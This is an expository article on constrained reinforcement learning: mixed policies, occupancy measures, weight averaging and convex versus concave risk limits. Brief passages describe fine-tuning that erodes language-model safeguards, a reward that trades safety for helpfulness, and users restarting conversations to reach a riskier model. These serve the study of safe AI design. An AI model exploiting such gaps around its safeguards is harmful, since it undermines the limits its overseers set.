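# Convex constraints and concave utilities over mixed policies: when a safe, near-optimal policy can be found by interpolation

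## The problem: the best policy under a safety limit

Constrained decision making is the study of choosing the most useful course of action when some measure of harm must stay under a limit. For example, a doctor wants the treatment that helps a patient most while keeping the dose below a dangerous level, and a government in an epidemic wants the measures that hurt the economy least while holding down infections. Operations researchers and control engineers have studied such problems mathematically for decades. Much of the recent work comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring a high reward.

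A decision maker often knows one policy that is safe but of little use, and another that is far more useful but too risky. A lottery that picks between them at random, with suitable odds, gives something in between. If the measure of risk is convex and the measure of usefulness is concave (both terms are defined below), some such lottery stays within the safety limit, and we can prove a bound on how far it falls short of the best policy.

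In words, the problem is to find, among all the policies whose cost is at most the limit, one with the highest utility. In symbols:

maximise U(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b

A policy π is a rule for what to do in each situation. Its utility U(π) is the quantity to maximise. Its cost C(π) measures risk or harm, and the limit b is the highest cost allowed. A policy is feasible if C(π) ≤ b. A solution is a feasible policy with the highest utility of any feasible policy.

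### States, actions and policies

The usual model of repeated decisions under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. Feinberg and Shwartz's *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* defines it by a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. At each step, the decision maker sees the current state, picks an action and collects the reward. The system then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. For a delivery firm, a state might record where the vans are, which parcels are waiting and whether the roads are icy. An action sends a van along a particular route at a chosen speed, and the reward is the value of the parcels it delivers.

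A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a randomised policy gives each action a probability. Feinberg and Shwartz note that authors do not all agree on whether a "stationary policy" can be randomised.

Because chance affects what happens, the same policy can turn out well on one run and badly on the next, so the utility of a policy is an average over runs. The most common choice is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

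U(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E means the average over everything random, r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Cost has the same form, with a second number c in place of the reward:

C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

If c is 1 whenever a van has an accident and 0 otherwise, then C(π) is the expected number of accidents, with later ones discounted.

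A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with one or more costs, each with its own limit. Eitan Altman gave the theory its standard form in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the book as a treatment of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) call Altman's form the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. The problem in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) is the one above, with d for the limit. Some papers use a mathematically equivalent form that sets a minimum on a utility instead of a maximum on a cost. For example, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) require a second utility of at least b in *Last-Iterate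 Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*.

The standard form limits the average cost across runs, so a limit of two expected accidents still allows a run with six. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with a stricter kind of limit that must hold at every step, such as a maximum torque for a robot arm, where one breach can ruin the hardware, or a minimum distance between a driverless car and everything around it.

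Adding a limit also changes what a best policy looks like. In an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is best from every starting point. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, contains a small example in which this fails. There are two states, left and right. The decision maker can stay or move right from the left state, but can only stay in the right state. Each step gives two scores. The decision maker must maximise the first while keeping the average of the second at or above zero. Staying on the left gives zero on both scores, staying on the right gives one on both, and moving from left to right gives one on the first and minus one on the second.

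Suppose that only the first step counts and that the process starts on the left with probability 3/4. A policy that always moves has an average second score of −3/4 + 1/4 = −1/2, so it is infeasible. A policy that always stays is feasible and worth 1/4. A policy that moves with probability 1/3 has a second score of zero and is worth 1/2, twice as much as the best deterministic policy. The best probability of moving depends on how often the process starts on the left, and Ding and colleagues also point out this dependence on the start for constrained problems in general. A feasible policy can never move if the process always starts on the left, but the best policy always moves if the process starts there half the time or less.

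A single constraint is enough to make randomness necessary, as the two-state example shows, although Kushwaha and colleagues mention this need in connection with several constraints at once. For this reason, *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) searches over all randomised policies.

### A limit instead of a penalty

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against treating safety as "merely another reward term", although it would be simpler to subtract a penalty from the reward for every accident and maximise what remains. One of its examples is a drone that achieves high data throughput by flying too close to obstacles, which no operator would accept at any throughput. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, add that a separate limit stops a learning system from gaining a high reward through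 harmful behaviour.

A limit is also more practical than a penalty, because operators tend to state their requirements as rates and nobody knows in advance which penalty will produce a given rate. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, makes this point about models that answer questions on images and text. The usual method is to combine harm and helpfulness into one reward, train the model, check the result, then adjust the mix and repeat. Han set limits of 10% for harmful help and 10% for refusals of legitimate requests, and maximised reward subject to both. On adversarial prompts kept out of training, the rate of harmful answers was 4.8%, compared with 8.9% under the usual method.

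That result depended on measuring the cost accurately. Han's automatic scorer put the refusal rate at 18% on a set of responses where the labels gave 2%. A policy well inside the limit therefore looked infeasible, and training worked to reduce refusals that were already rare. With the uncorrected scorer, harmful answers fell only to 7.6%. The C in the formula is always a measured cost, so a policy that appears feasible can still violate the intended limit if the measurement is wrong.

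Some systems are meant to get the best result within a limit but don't literally solve the constrained problem. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, used to train OpenAI's GPT-5, that is meant to maximise helpfulness within the constraints of a safety policy. The training reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer gets a reward of 0. But an answer with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.8 gets 0.72, more than a perfectly safe answer with helpfulness 0.6, so near the boundary the reward still trades safety against helpfulness. A true limit would exclude the more helpful answer if it were too unsafe, however helpful it was.

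### Mixed policies

A mixed policy is a probability distribution over policies. To carry it out, an agent draws one policy at random before taking any action, then follows that policy for the whole episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) defines it this way, and *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses the same definition under the name "mixture policy". For example, a dispatcher with two delivery plans might roll a die on Monday morning, then run the faster plan all week if it lands on six and the slower plan all week otherwise. Rolling the die again at every junction would be a different procedure and would generally give different results.

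With two policies, a safer π₀ and a riskier π₁, the mixed policy has the form

wπ₁ + (1 − w)π₀

where the interpolation weight w is the probability of drawing the riskier one. For the dispatcher, w is 1/6. At w = 0 the mixture is simply the safer policy, and at w = 1 it is the riskier one.

For expected sums of the kind above, Miryoosefi and colleagues write the value of a mixture as the average of the separate policies' values, each weighted by that policy's probability. If the faster plan averages 120 parcels a week and the slower plan 60, the dispatcher's lottery averages 120 × 1/6 + 60 × 5/6 = 70.

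### Convex, concave and linear

For other measures of cost and utility, the mixture's value need not be the weighted average of the two policies' values. Three terms describe what can happen. They are easiest to see on a graph of the mixture's value against the weight w, from 0 to 1, with a straight line joining the two ends of the curve.

A measure is convex if the value of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the values of its parts. Between any two points, its graph lies on or below the straight line joining them.

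A measure is concave if its value for a mixture of policies is at least the weighted average of its values for the individual policies. For a mixture of two policies, plotting the measure against the mixing weight gives a curve that never falls below the straight line between its endpoints.

A measure is linear if its value for a mixture of policies is exactly the weighted average of its values for those policies, so its curve is a straight line.

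For a cost, convexity means

C(wπ₁ + (1 − w)π₀) ≤ wC(π₁) + (1 − w)C(π₀)

and concavity of the utility is the same statement with U for C and ≥ for ≤. Together they make lotteries predictable in the direction that matters. Someone who knows the costs of two policies can average them and be sure that the mixture costs no more than the result. Averaging the utilities gives a figure that the mixture is sure to reach. Neither step requires trying the mixture out. Linear measures satisfy both conditions, since a straight line counts as convex and as concave, so the standard constrained Markov decision process meets both assumptions automatically.

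The broader definitions cover requirements that expected sums alone cannot express. In one experiment, Miryoosefi and colleagues looked for a policy that crosses a grid without travelling too far, seldom hits a rock, and spreads its visits almost evenly over the grid. Distance travelled and rock hits are expected sums and therefore linear. Unevenness, if measured as the distance between the average pattern of visits and a perfectly even one, is convex but not linear. Two policies that each favour a different half of the grid are both uneven, but choosing between them with equal probability can make the average pattern much more even.

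### The example of a delivery fleet

Suppose a firm runs a fleet of delivery vans and can choose among four policies, each a complete rule for dispatch, routes and speeds. The firm compares the policies only by the expected number of accidents over the year and the value of the deliveries. It allows at most two expected accidents.

| Policy | Expected accidents, C | Value, U | Feasible at b = 2? |
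|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Cautious | 1 | 40 | yes |
| Moderate | 3 | 80 | no |
| Bold | 5 | 100 | no |

Without lotteries, moderate and bold are ruled out because they exceed the limit. Cautious is better than idle, so it is the best permitted policy, with a value of 40. It causes only half as many accidents as the limit allows, while moderate, which is worth twice as much, exceeds it by one accident. Cautious remains the best single policy at any limit from 1 up to just below 3. At 3, moderate is permitted and the best value jumps to 80.

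People who build safe learning systems usually have a fallback policy they trust. Wendl and colleagues, for example, assume a conservative policy, obtained from old data or a simulator, that meets the limit but performs below the best. The policy the builders would like to run is often too risky, or at least not yet known to be safe. Ni and Kamgarpour's method learns in simulation one policy that is safe on every task it might meet, along with a set of high-reward policies, any of which may break the limit on the real task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes the same tension in language models, where those that put safety first can refuse too much and those tuned for helpfulness can produce unsafe answers. A model that refuses every request corresponds to the idle fleet. Builders want a policy between the two extremes, with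 a guarantee that it respects the limit and a figure for how much usefulness it gives up.

For the fleet, the natural candidate is a lottery that sometimes draws one of the two forbidden policies and otherwise a permitted one. Can it keep expected accidents at two or fewer and be worth more than 40?

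## Drawing a policy once, mixing at every step, and averaging weights

Such a lottery exists for the delivery fleet. Suppose the firm flips a fair coin on 1 January and runs the moderate policy all year if the coin lands heads, or the cautious policy if it lands tails. The expected number of accidents is 3 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 = 2, exactly the limit. The expected value is 80 × 1/2 + 40 × 1/2 = 60, compared with 40 for the best single policy within the limit.

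This arithmetic works because the firm flips the coin once and then follows the chosen policy throughout. Randomising between the policies at every step and averaging the weights of two neural networks are also called interpolation, but the arithmetic doesn't generally hold for either method. Both can turn two safe policies into an unsafe one.

### One draw at the start

The proof for the lottery takes one line and rests on the law of total expectation: the average of a quantity is the average of its values in each case, weighted by the probability of that case. Let X be any number that one can work out from the record of a whole episode. If the draw picks π₁, the episode unfolds exactly as if the agent had been following π₁ all along, and likewise for π₀. So

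E[X] = wE₁[X] + (1 − w)E₀[X]

where E₁ and E₀ are the averages under π₁ and π₀ alone. X can be the discounted sum of rewards, the number of accidents, or a number that is 1 if any accident happens and 0 otherwise. Expected rewards, expected costs and the probabilities of events are therefore all linear in the lottery.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, write out this argument for reward and cost. They show that if lotteries are available and some infeasible policy earns more than the best feasible one, the best policy that satisfies the constraint has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit. If its cost were below the limit, a lottery with a small chance of the infeasible policy could earn more without exceeding the limit. To write a lottery as a single policy, they add a flag to the state that records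 the result of the draw and never changes afterwards.

The coin sets the weights w and 1 − w, so the formula holds whatever the transition probabilities are. Suppose the firm doesn't know whether the winter will be mild or icy. The cautious policy causes 0.5 expected accidents in a mild winter and 1 in an icy one, and the moderate policy causes 2 and 3. The coin flip then gives 1.25 in a mild winter and 2 in an icy one, so it respects the limit without a forecast. Upper bounds are also enough. If the cautious policy never causes more than 1 expected accident and the moderate policy never causes more than 3, the coin flip never causes more than 2. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, use this property in an algorithm that mixes with a known safe policy while it is still learning the transition probabilities.

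The draw must be independent of everything else that affects the outcome. If a manager looked at the forecast first and chose the moderate policy whenever ice was likely, the manager might still use that policy in half of all years over the long run, but the expected number of accidents in an icy year would be 3.

Learning algorithms often end by drawing a policy at random in this way. The algorithm in *Double Duality* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) runs for T rounds, and its guarantee is for a policy drawn with equal probability from the T policies it tried. Ding and colleagues object that such an average can hide large swings, with some of the T policies well over the limit and others well under it.

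### A fresh draw at every step

A per-step mixture averages the action probabilities in each state:

π(a | s) = wπ₁(a | s) + (1 − w)π₀(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. It looks like the lottery, and it needs no memory of an earlier draw. But the agent can now start with one policy's plan and continue with the other's.

A van has to carry a parcel across town in two stages along a river. At each stage the driver chooses the left bank or the right bank. Changing banks between stages means crossing a weak bridge, which causes an accident and loses the parcel. The policies "left, left" and "right, right" never change banks, so each is perfectly safe and worth 1. A fair lottery that picks one of them before the trip is also perfectly safe and worth 1.

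If the driver instead flips the coin at each stage, there are four possible routes, each with probability 1/4, and two of them cross the bridge. The expected number of accidents and the expected value are both 1/2, although neither of the original policies had any accidents.

With other odds, the chance of crossing the bridge is 2w(1 − w), which is zero at w = 0 and w = 1 and positive in between. The cost curve therefore lies above the straight line between its ends and the utility curve lies below its own, the opposite of what happens with a convex cost and a concave utility. The problem gets worse on longer journeys. Over ten stages, with a fair coin at each, the chance of staying on one bank throughout is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512.

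The per-step mixture can also do better than both policies. If only the routes that changed banks delivered the parcel, both original policies would have value 0 and the per-step mixture would have value 1/2. So the values of the two policies do not bound the value of their per-step mixture from above or below.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove a general statement of this kind in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*. They construct a constrained Markov decision process in which the value is not concave in the policy's parameters and the set of safe parameters is not convex. The van example has both properties when the parameters are the action probabilities, since the point halfway between two safe policies is unsafe. This nonconvexity is one reason the best per-step mixture is hard to find.

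If two policies differ at only one step, drawing one of them at that step has the same effect as drawing one at the start. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) relies on this and mixes only such pairs.

### Small steps away from a known policy

Per-step mixtures do have a guarantee when w is small. Kakade and Langford (2002) introduced conservative policy iteration in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* to improve a policy without risking a large loss. The usual methods at the time replaced the current policy entirely with one that looked better according to rough estimates, and errors in the estimates could make the new policy much worse. Conservative policy iteration moves only a fraction w of the way toward the new policy.

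The bound uses the notion of an advantage. The advantage of an action in a state is what the agent gains by taking that action once and then going back to its current policy π₀, compared with following π₀ throughout. Let A be the average advantage of π₁'s actions over the states that π₀ visits. For each single state, one can also average the advantage over the actions that π₁ might take there. Let M be the largest such average, ignoring its sign. With utility rescaled to the size of one step's reward, the per-step mixture π satisfies

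U(π) − U(π₀) ≥ w/(1 − γ) × [A − 2wγM / (1 − γ(1 − w))]

The gain is proportional to w and the penalty is of order w², so whenever A is positive, the gain exceeds the penalty for small enough w. A correctly gives the effect of a single departure from π₀, because the agent departs in a state that π₀ would have reached anyway and then returns to π₀. A is wrong only when the agent departs at least twice in the same stretch of time, and the probability of that is of order w².

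The steps guaranteed to improve the policy are tiny. If no reward exceeds R, Kakade and Langford recommend w = (1 − γ)A/(4R), which guarantees an improvement of at least A²/(8R). With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and a fairly large advantage of 0.2, the weight and the guaranteed gain are both 0.005. They add that one can build a two-state example in which the bound is exact for every w, so a sharper analysis could not improve it in general. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) extends the method to problems with too many states to list in a table.

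The same inequality, with its signs reversed, limits how fast the cost can rise. That limit depends on the extra cost of inserting one of π₁'s actions into a run of π₀, which cannot be inferred from π₁'s own cost. For example, the policy "right, right" has zero cost, but a driver who follows "left, left" and chooses right once ends up on the bridge, so even a small w adds an accident risk of about 2w. Bounding the cost of a per-step mixture therefore requires knowing what happens when each policy acts in situations the other has created, whereas the cost of a lottery can be bounded from the costs of its two policies alone.

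### Occupancy measures and the policy that copies a lottery

The per-step mixture fails on the river because it uses the same odds in every state. If the odds can vary by state, a memoryless policy can reproduce the lottery's averages exactly. We can find those odds using the occupancy measure.

A policy's occupancy measure q assigns to each state s and action a the expected number of times that the policy visits s and takes a there, with later visits discounted if rewards are. Utility and cost then become simple weighted sums:

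U = Σ q(s, a)r(s, a) and C = Σ q(s, a)c(s, a)

Not every list of numbers is an occupancy measure, because an agent can only leave a state that it has entered. The flow equations express this. For every state s′,

Σₐ q(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)q(s, a)

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking a in s, and the sum on the right runs over all states and actions. The left side counts visits to s′ and the right side counts starts there plus arrivals from elsewhere. (In an episode of fixed length, such as the van's, γ is 1.) Any q that satisfies these equations and has no negative entries is the occupancy measure of some policy.

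The equations are linear, so a weighted average of two solutions is another solution. The solutions form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid with finitely many corners, and Li and colleagues note that the number of linear conditions needed to describe it grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs. The constrained problem is then a linear program, which is among the easiest constrained problems to solve, even though the utility is not concave in the policy. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. A single cost limit cuts the solid with one plane, so some best point lies at a corner or on an edge between two corners, and a lottery over at most two deterministic policies is enough to reach it.

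To get back from an occupancy measure to a policy, divide the visits to each state-action pair by all the visits to that state:

π(a | s) = q(s, a) / Σₐ′ q(s, a′)

The lottery has the occupancy measure wq₁ + (1 − w)q₀, again by the law of total expectation. Putting this into the formula gives a single Markov policy, which looks only at the current state and has the same expected rewards and costs as the lottery. The numbers for the van are as follows.

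| State and action | "Left, left" | "Right, right" | Fair lottery | Per-step mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, go left | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Start, go right | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| On left bank, go left | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| On left bank, go right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| On right bank, go left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| On right bank, go right | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In the lottery column, all visits to the left bank continue left and all visits to the right bank continue right. So the converted policy flips a fair coin at the start, then stays on whichever bank it is on and never crosses the bridge.

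In general, the converted policy gives π₁'s actions in state s the weight

wq₁(s) / [wq₁(s) + (1 − w)q₀(s)]

where q₁(s) and q₀(s) are the total visits to s under each policy. In an episode that passes through each state at most once, this is the probability that the lottery drew π₁, given that the agent has arrived in s. On the left bank it is zero for "right, right", because that policy never goes there.

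These visit counts depend on the transition probabilities, and so does the converted policy. Suppose the firm believes that roadworks divert one in five of the vans that set out on the left and send them to the right bank. A diverted van that follows "left, left" then crosses the bridge. Under this belief, a fair lottery puts the van on the right bank with probability 0.6. The "left, left" policy accounts for 0.1 of that, so the converted policy chooses left there with probability 0.1/0.6, or 1/6. If there are no roadworks, the van reaches the right bank half the time and crosses the bridge on one in six of those trips, so the accident risk is 1/12. The lottery would have had no accidents. Conversion therefore gives up the lottery's guarantee, which holds under every transition model, for a result that is exact only in the model used to compute it.

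The conversion also needs a state that records everything the cost depends on. If the second stage looked the same to the driver from either bank, no rule based on what the driver sees could reproduce the lottery. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) face this problem in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, where the limit is on the probability that the whole path stays within a safe set. They add a binary variable to the state that switches permanently to 0 when the path leaves the set, and show that a mixture of two deterministic policies is then optimal.

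Memory can also remove the dependence on the model. Game theorists distinguish a mixed strategy, which is a lottery over complete plans, from a behavioural strategy, which randomises at each decision. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that if a player never forgets anything, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that gives the same outcome probabilities, whatever the other players do. Schmid and colleagues use the corresponding result for control, which says that mixed policies are equivalent to randomised policies that may depend on the whole history. At each step, the agent uses its own past actions to work out how likely the lottery is to have drawn each policy, and weights the policies accordingly. The transition probabilities cancel out of this calculation because they are the same for both policies. For example, a driver who remembers setting out on the left keeps choosing left even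 after a diversion, as under the lottery.

### Averaging the weights of two networks

An occupancy measure has an entry for every state-action pair, which is far too many for a robot with a camera or a system that writes text. For this reason, *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (2022) searches over the parameters of a policy instead. In modern systems these parameters are the weights of a neural network, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. If two networks have the same architecture, anyone can average them number by number:

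θ = wθ₁ + (1 − w)θ₀

where θ₁ and θ₀ are the two lists of weights. The result is one network that costs no more to run than either original, which makes the method popular. It is not a mixture of policies in any sense defined so far, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. A network with only two weights shows how badly this can go. It multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second. With weights 1 and 1 it returns the input unchanged, and with weights −1 and −1 it does the same. The average network has weights 0 and 0 and returns zero for every input.

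Larger networks have the same problem, since two of them can do the same job with their parts in a different order. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) measures it in networks made of several specialised sub-networks. On a standard handwritten-digit test, the original networks were about 97% accurate, and plain averaging lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points along the path between them. Rearranging one network's parts to line up with the other's before averaging reduced the drop to about 2 points.

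Averaging works much better when both networks come from the same pre-trained model. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, made this the basis of a method for trading off several goals. They train one copy of a model on each reward and then average the copies. Their working hypothesis is that every reward R satisfies

R(wθ₁ + (1 − w)θ₀) ≥ wR(θ₁) + (1 − w)R(θ₀)

This is the inequality for a concave utility, with weights in place of policies. If one of the rewards were the negative of the cost, the inequality would also give the convexity that a safety limit needs, and averaging weights would be as predictable as drawing one of the policies at random. But nobody has proved the inequality in general. Rame and colleagues prove an approximate version for rewards that are quadratic in the weights, which is a reasonable approximation only when the two networks' weights are close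 together. They say the inequality fails for networks trained from scratch.

Some papers use the term "linear mode connectivity" for a weaker condition. *Self-Soupervision* (2026) requires accuracy along the path to be at least the weighted average of the accuracies at the two ends, as above, while *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) requires only that the error not rise noticeably above that of the worse end. The weaker condition can't ensure that an interpolated policy meets a safety limit, because the worse end already breaks it.

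### What tests of weight averaging have found

The 2023 tests favoured the hypothesis. Rame and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to write complete summaries and another to write factual ones. Averaging their weights produced models that scored above the straight line between the two originals' scores. They found the same in image captioning, image generation and several other tasks. The test closest to safety used simulated walking figures. A "risky" walker was rewarded only for speed, and a "cautious" one also paid a penalty for large movements. Averages of the two again scored above the straight line, although a walker trained directly on a halfway penalty did slightly better. The penalty measured effort, not falls or injuries, so this evidence is more about a trade-off between rewards than about harm.

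Later results are mixed. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) averages two models that generate traffic scenarios for testing driverless cars, one tuned for realism and the other for danger. Its reward curves lie strictly above the line. *Self-Soupervision* finds that averaging also works for models trained without labels by different methods, but notes that few such cases are known.

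*Diffract* (2026) finds that whether averages fall above or below the straight line depends on how much training the shared starting model has had. The study took language models at several stages of pre-training, trained copies further on different material, such as mathematics and ordinary text, and averaged the copies. The averages fell below the line when the starting model had seen 20 billion tokens (pieces of words) and roughly on it at 400 billion. At 4 trillion they were above it, clearly for a model with 7 billion weights but only mildly for one with 1 billion. At every stage, an average did worse than a model trained directly on a blend of the material. So the inequality seems to be a property that large models acquire with thorough training, which is encouraging for current systems but doesn't guarantee that it holds for a particular pair.

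*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) shows that performance can worsen suddenly along the path between two models' weights. It takes copies of a model tuned by different methods to solve school mathematics problems, averages the weights of pairs of copies in varying proportions, and measures how improbable the correct answer is under each average. For some pairs, this error changed steadily from one end of the path to the other. For one pair, it rose steeply past the midpoint, with readings of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64, so testing only the first half of the path would have given no warning. One of that pair's two methods produces longer answers, which inflates the measure, but the paper concludes that averaging destroys the solution even after allowing for this.

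This was a collapse of skill; the closest result for safety is theoretical. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) starts from the observation that training a language model on harmless mathematics problems can break its safeguards. The paper argues that safe behaviour depends on a small set of directions in the space of weights. Training on an unrelated task hardly moves the model in those directions at first, so the model appears to stay safe. Under stated conditions on the geometry, the paper proves that safety must then degrade as training continues. The theorem concerns the path that training takes, not the straight line between two finished models, so it does not settle how averaging affects safety. It does give a reason to doubt that a path that starts safe will stay safe, and therefore to measure the harm of every average one intends to use.

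Even when weight averaging works well, it is a poor substitute for drawing a policy once. Rame and colleagues explain the success of their method by showing that, when two networks are close, averaging their weights approximates averaging their predictions. For a policy, averaging predictions at each step is the same, or nearly the same, as mixing at every step. Averaging a network that learned "left, left" with one that learned "right, right" could therefore produce a network that crosses the bridge half the time.

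A developer with two language models can mix them by keeping both and picking one at random at the start of each conversation. This requires storing both models but takes no extra computation, because only one runs at a time. The expected harm per conversation is exactly the weighted average of the two models' expected harms, as long as the draw is independent of the user. That independence fails if users can restart a conversation until they get the riskier model.

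## Which safety constraints are convex and which utilities are concave

The expected cost of a lottery over policies is the weighted average of their expected costs, whether the policies are dispatch plans or language models. But many safety requirements limit something other than an expected total. A bank regulator may limit the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, and a hospital may insist that a dose never exceed a certain level. Some of these limits still hold when a lottery mixes policies that each meet them, but others can fail. A risk measure's reputation for prudence doesn't reliably indicate whether its limit will hold.

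### Convex feasible sets and convex costs

A convex cost function always gives a convex feasible set, meaning that every lottery between two feasible policies is also feasible. This is because the lottery's cost is at most the weighted average of the two policies' costs, and that average is at most b if both costs are. However, the feasible set can be convex even when the cost function is not.

Suppose an operator allows an accident probability of at most 0.01. A lottery over policies has an accident probability equal to the weighted average of theirs, so the feasible set is convex. Restating the constraint as a limit of 0.1 on the square root of the probability leaves the feasible set unchanged, but the cost is no longer convex. If one policy never has an accident and another always does, their square-root costs are 0 and 1. A lottery that picks the second with probability 0.1 has an average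 cost of 0.1, which seems to just meet the limit, but its accident probability is 0.1, ten times what the operator allows.

If the feasible set is convex, any mixture of two safe policies is also safe. Mixing a safe policy with an unsafe one requires a convex cost, or a way to rewrite the limit so that the cost becomes convex, as squaring does here.

A cost is convex if it is a convex function of either the occupancy measure or the probability distribution of the total harm in a run, because a lottery over policies averages both exactly.

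### Costs that are convex

Expected cost is linear in lotteries, and so is the probability of an accident. Standard algorithms, however, need a cost that is a sum over steps, and the probability that a system ever leaves its safe set is not obviously such a sum. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, show how to write it as one. They use the flag of Schmid and colleagues, which stays at 1 until the system first leaves the safe set, and add a second flag that equals 1 only at the step when this happens. The second flag can be 1 at most once in a run, so its expected sum over all time is the probability of ever leaving. An older method adds up the probabilities of being outside the set at each step, which overstates the risk because a car that spends ten steps off the road is counted ten times.

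An operator may want a limit to hold under every plausible model of the world. The cost is then the largest of the expected costs under those models. A maximum of linear functions is convex, because under any single model a lottery between two policies has an expected cost no higher than the weighted average of their worst cases. Suppose a hill route causes 4 expected accidents in an icy winter and none in a wet one, while a valley route causes none in an icy winter and 4 in a wet one. Each route has a worst case of 4. A fair lottery between them causes 2 expected accidents in either winter, so it meets a limit of 2 that both routes break.

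The costs can also be uncertain. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) limits a policy's worst-case cost over a convex set of possible cost functions. This worst-case cost is again a maximum of linear functions, now infinitely many of them.

Some constraints keep a policy close to a reference, such as an expert or a trusted older system. One common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of d log(d/d*) over all situations, where d is the share of time the policy spends in a situation and d* is the reference's share. Suppose an expert driver spends a third of the time on motorways and two thirds on minor roads. A policy that uses only motorways has a divergence of log 3, about 1.10, and one that uses only minor roads has a divergence of log 1.5, about 0.41. The average of these two divergences is 0.75,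 but a fair lottery between the two policies has a divergence of 0.06. Grontas and colleagues mention that constraints that keep a policy close to a reference can help when a model of the environment is reliable only near the policy that produced its data.

The reference can also be a whole set of acceptable behaviours. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, limit the distance between a policy's occupancy measure and a target set, following Miryoosefi and colleagues. This distance is convex if the target set is. For a lottery over two policies, the average of their nearest points in the set, taken with the lottery's weights, is also in the set, and its distance from the lottery is at most the weighted average of the two policies' distances. The argument fails for a target set made of two separate pieces, because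 the averaged point could fall in the gap between them.

### Costs that mixing makes worse

Operators often care about how widely costs spread as well as about their average. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the usual measure of spread. A policy that always costs 0 has variance 0, and so does one that always costs 10. A fair lottery between them has a mean of 5 and always lands 5 away from it, so its variance is 25. In general

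Var(lottery) = wVar₁ + (1 − w)Var₀ + w(1 − w)(m₁ − m₀)²

where m₁ and m₀ are the mean costs of the two policies. The last term is never negative, so variance is concave in lotteries. A variance limit of 20 would permit both policies here and forbid the coin flip.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the mean cost in the worst cases, for example the worst tenth. Suppose one policy always costs 5, while another costs 10 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Half of the second policy's worst tenth costs 10 and half costs 0, so both policies have a CVaR of 5. In a fair lottery between them, 2.5% of runs cost 10 and 50% cost 5. The worst tenth is then 2.5% at 10 and 7.5% at 5, which averages 6.25, so the lottery violates a CVaR limit of 5 that both policies meet.

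A lottery's CVaR is at least the weighted average of its policies' CVaRs, so CVaR is concave in lotteries. Taking the worst tenth of each policy's runs separately selects a tenth of the lottery's runs, and their mean is that weighted average. The lottery's actual worst tenth must be at least as bad, so its mean is at least as high.

CVaR is known as a convex risk measure because it is convex in random variables, which are averaged when a stake is split between two risks. Suppose a merchant has a cargo worth 10 and two ships, each of which sinks with probability 0.1, independently of the other. If the whole cargo goes on one ship, the mean loss in the worst tenth of cases is 10. If half goes on each ship, it is 5.5. If the merchant flips a coin to decide which ship carries everything, it is still 10. A mixed policy randomizes like the coin flip, so we can't infer from the benefit of splitting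 the cargo that mixing policies also reduces CVaR.

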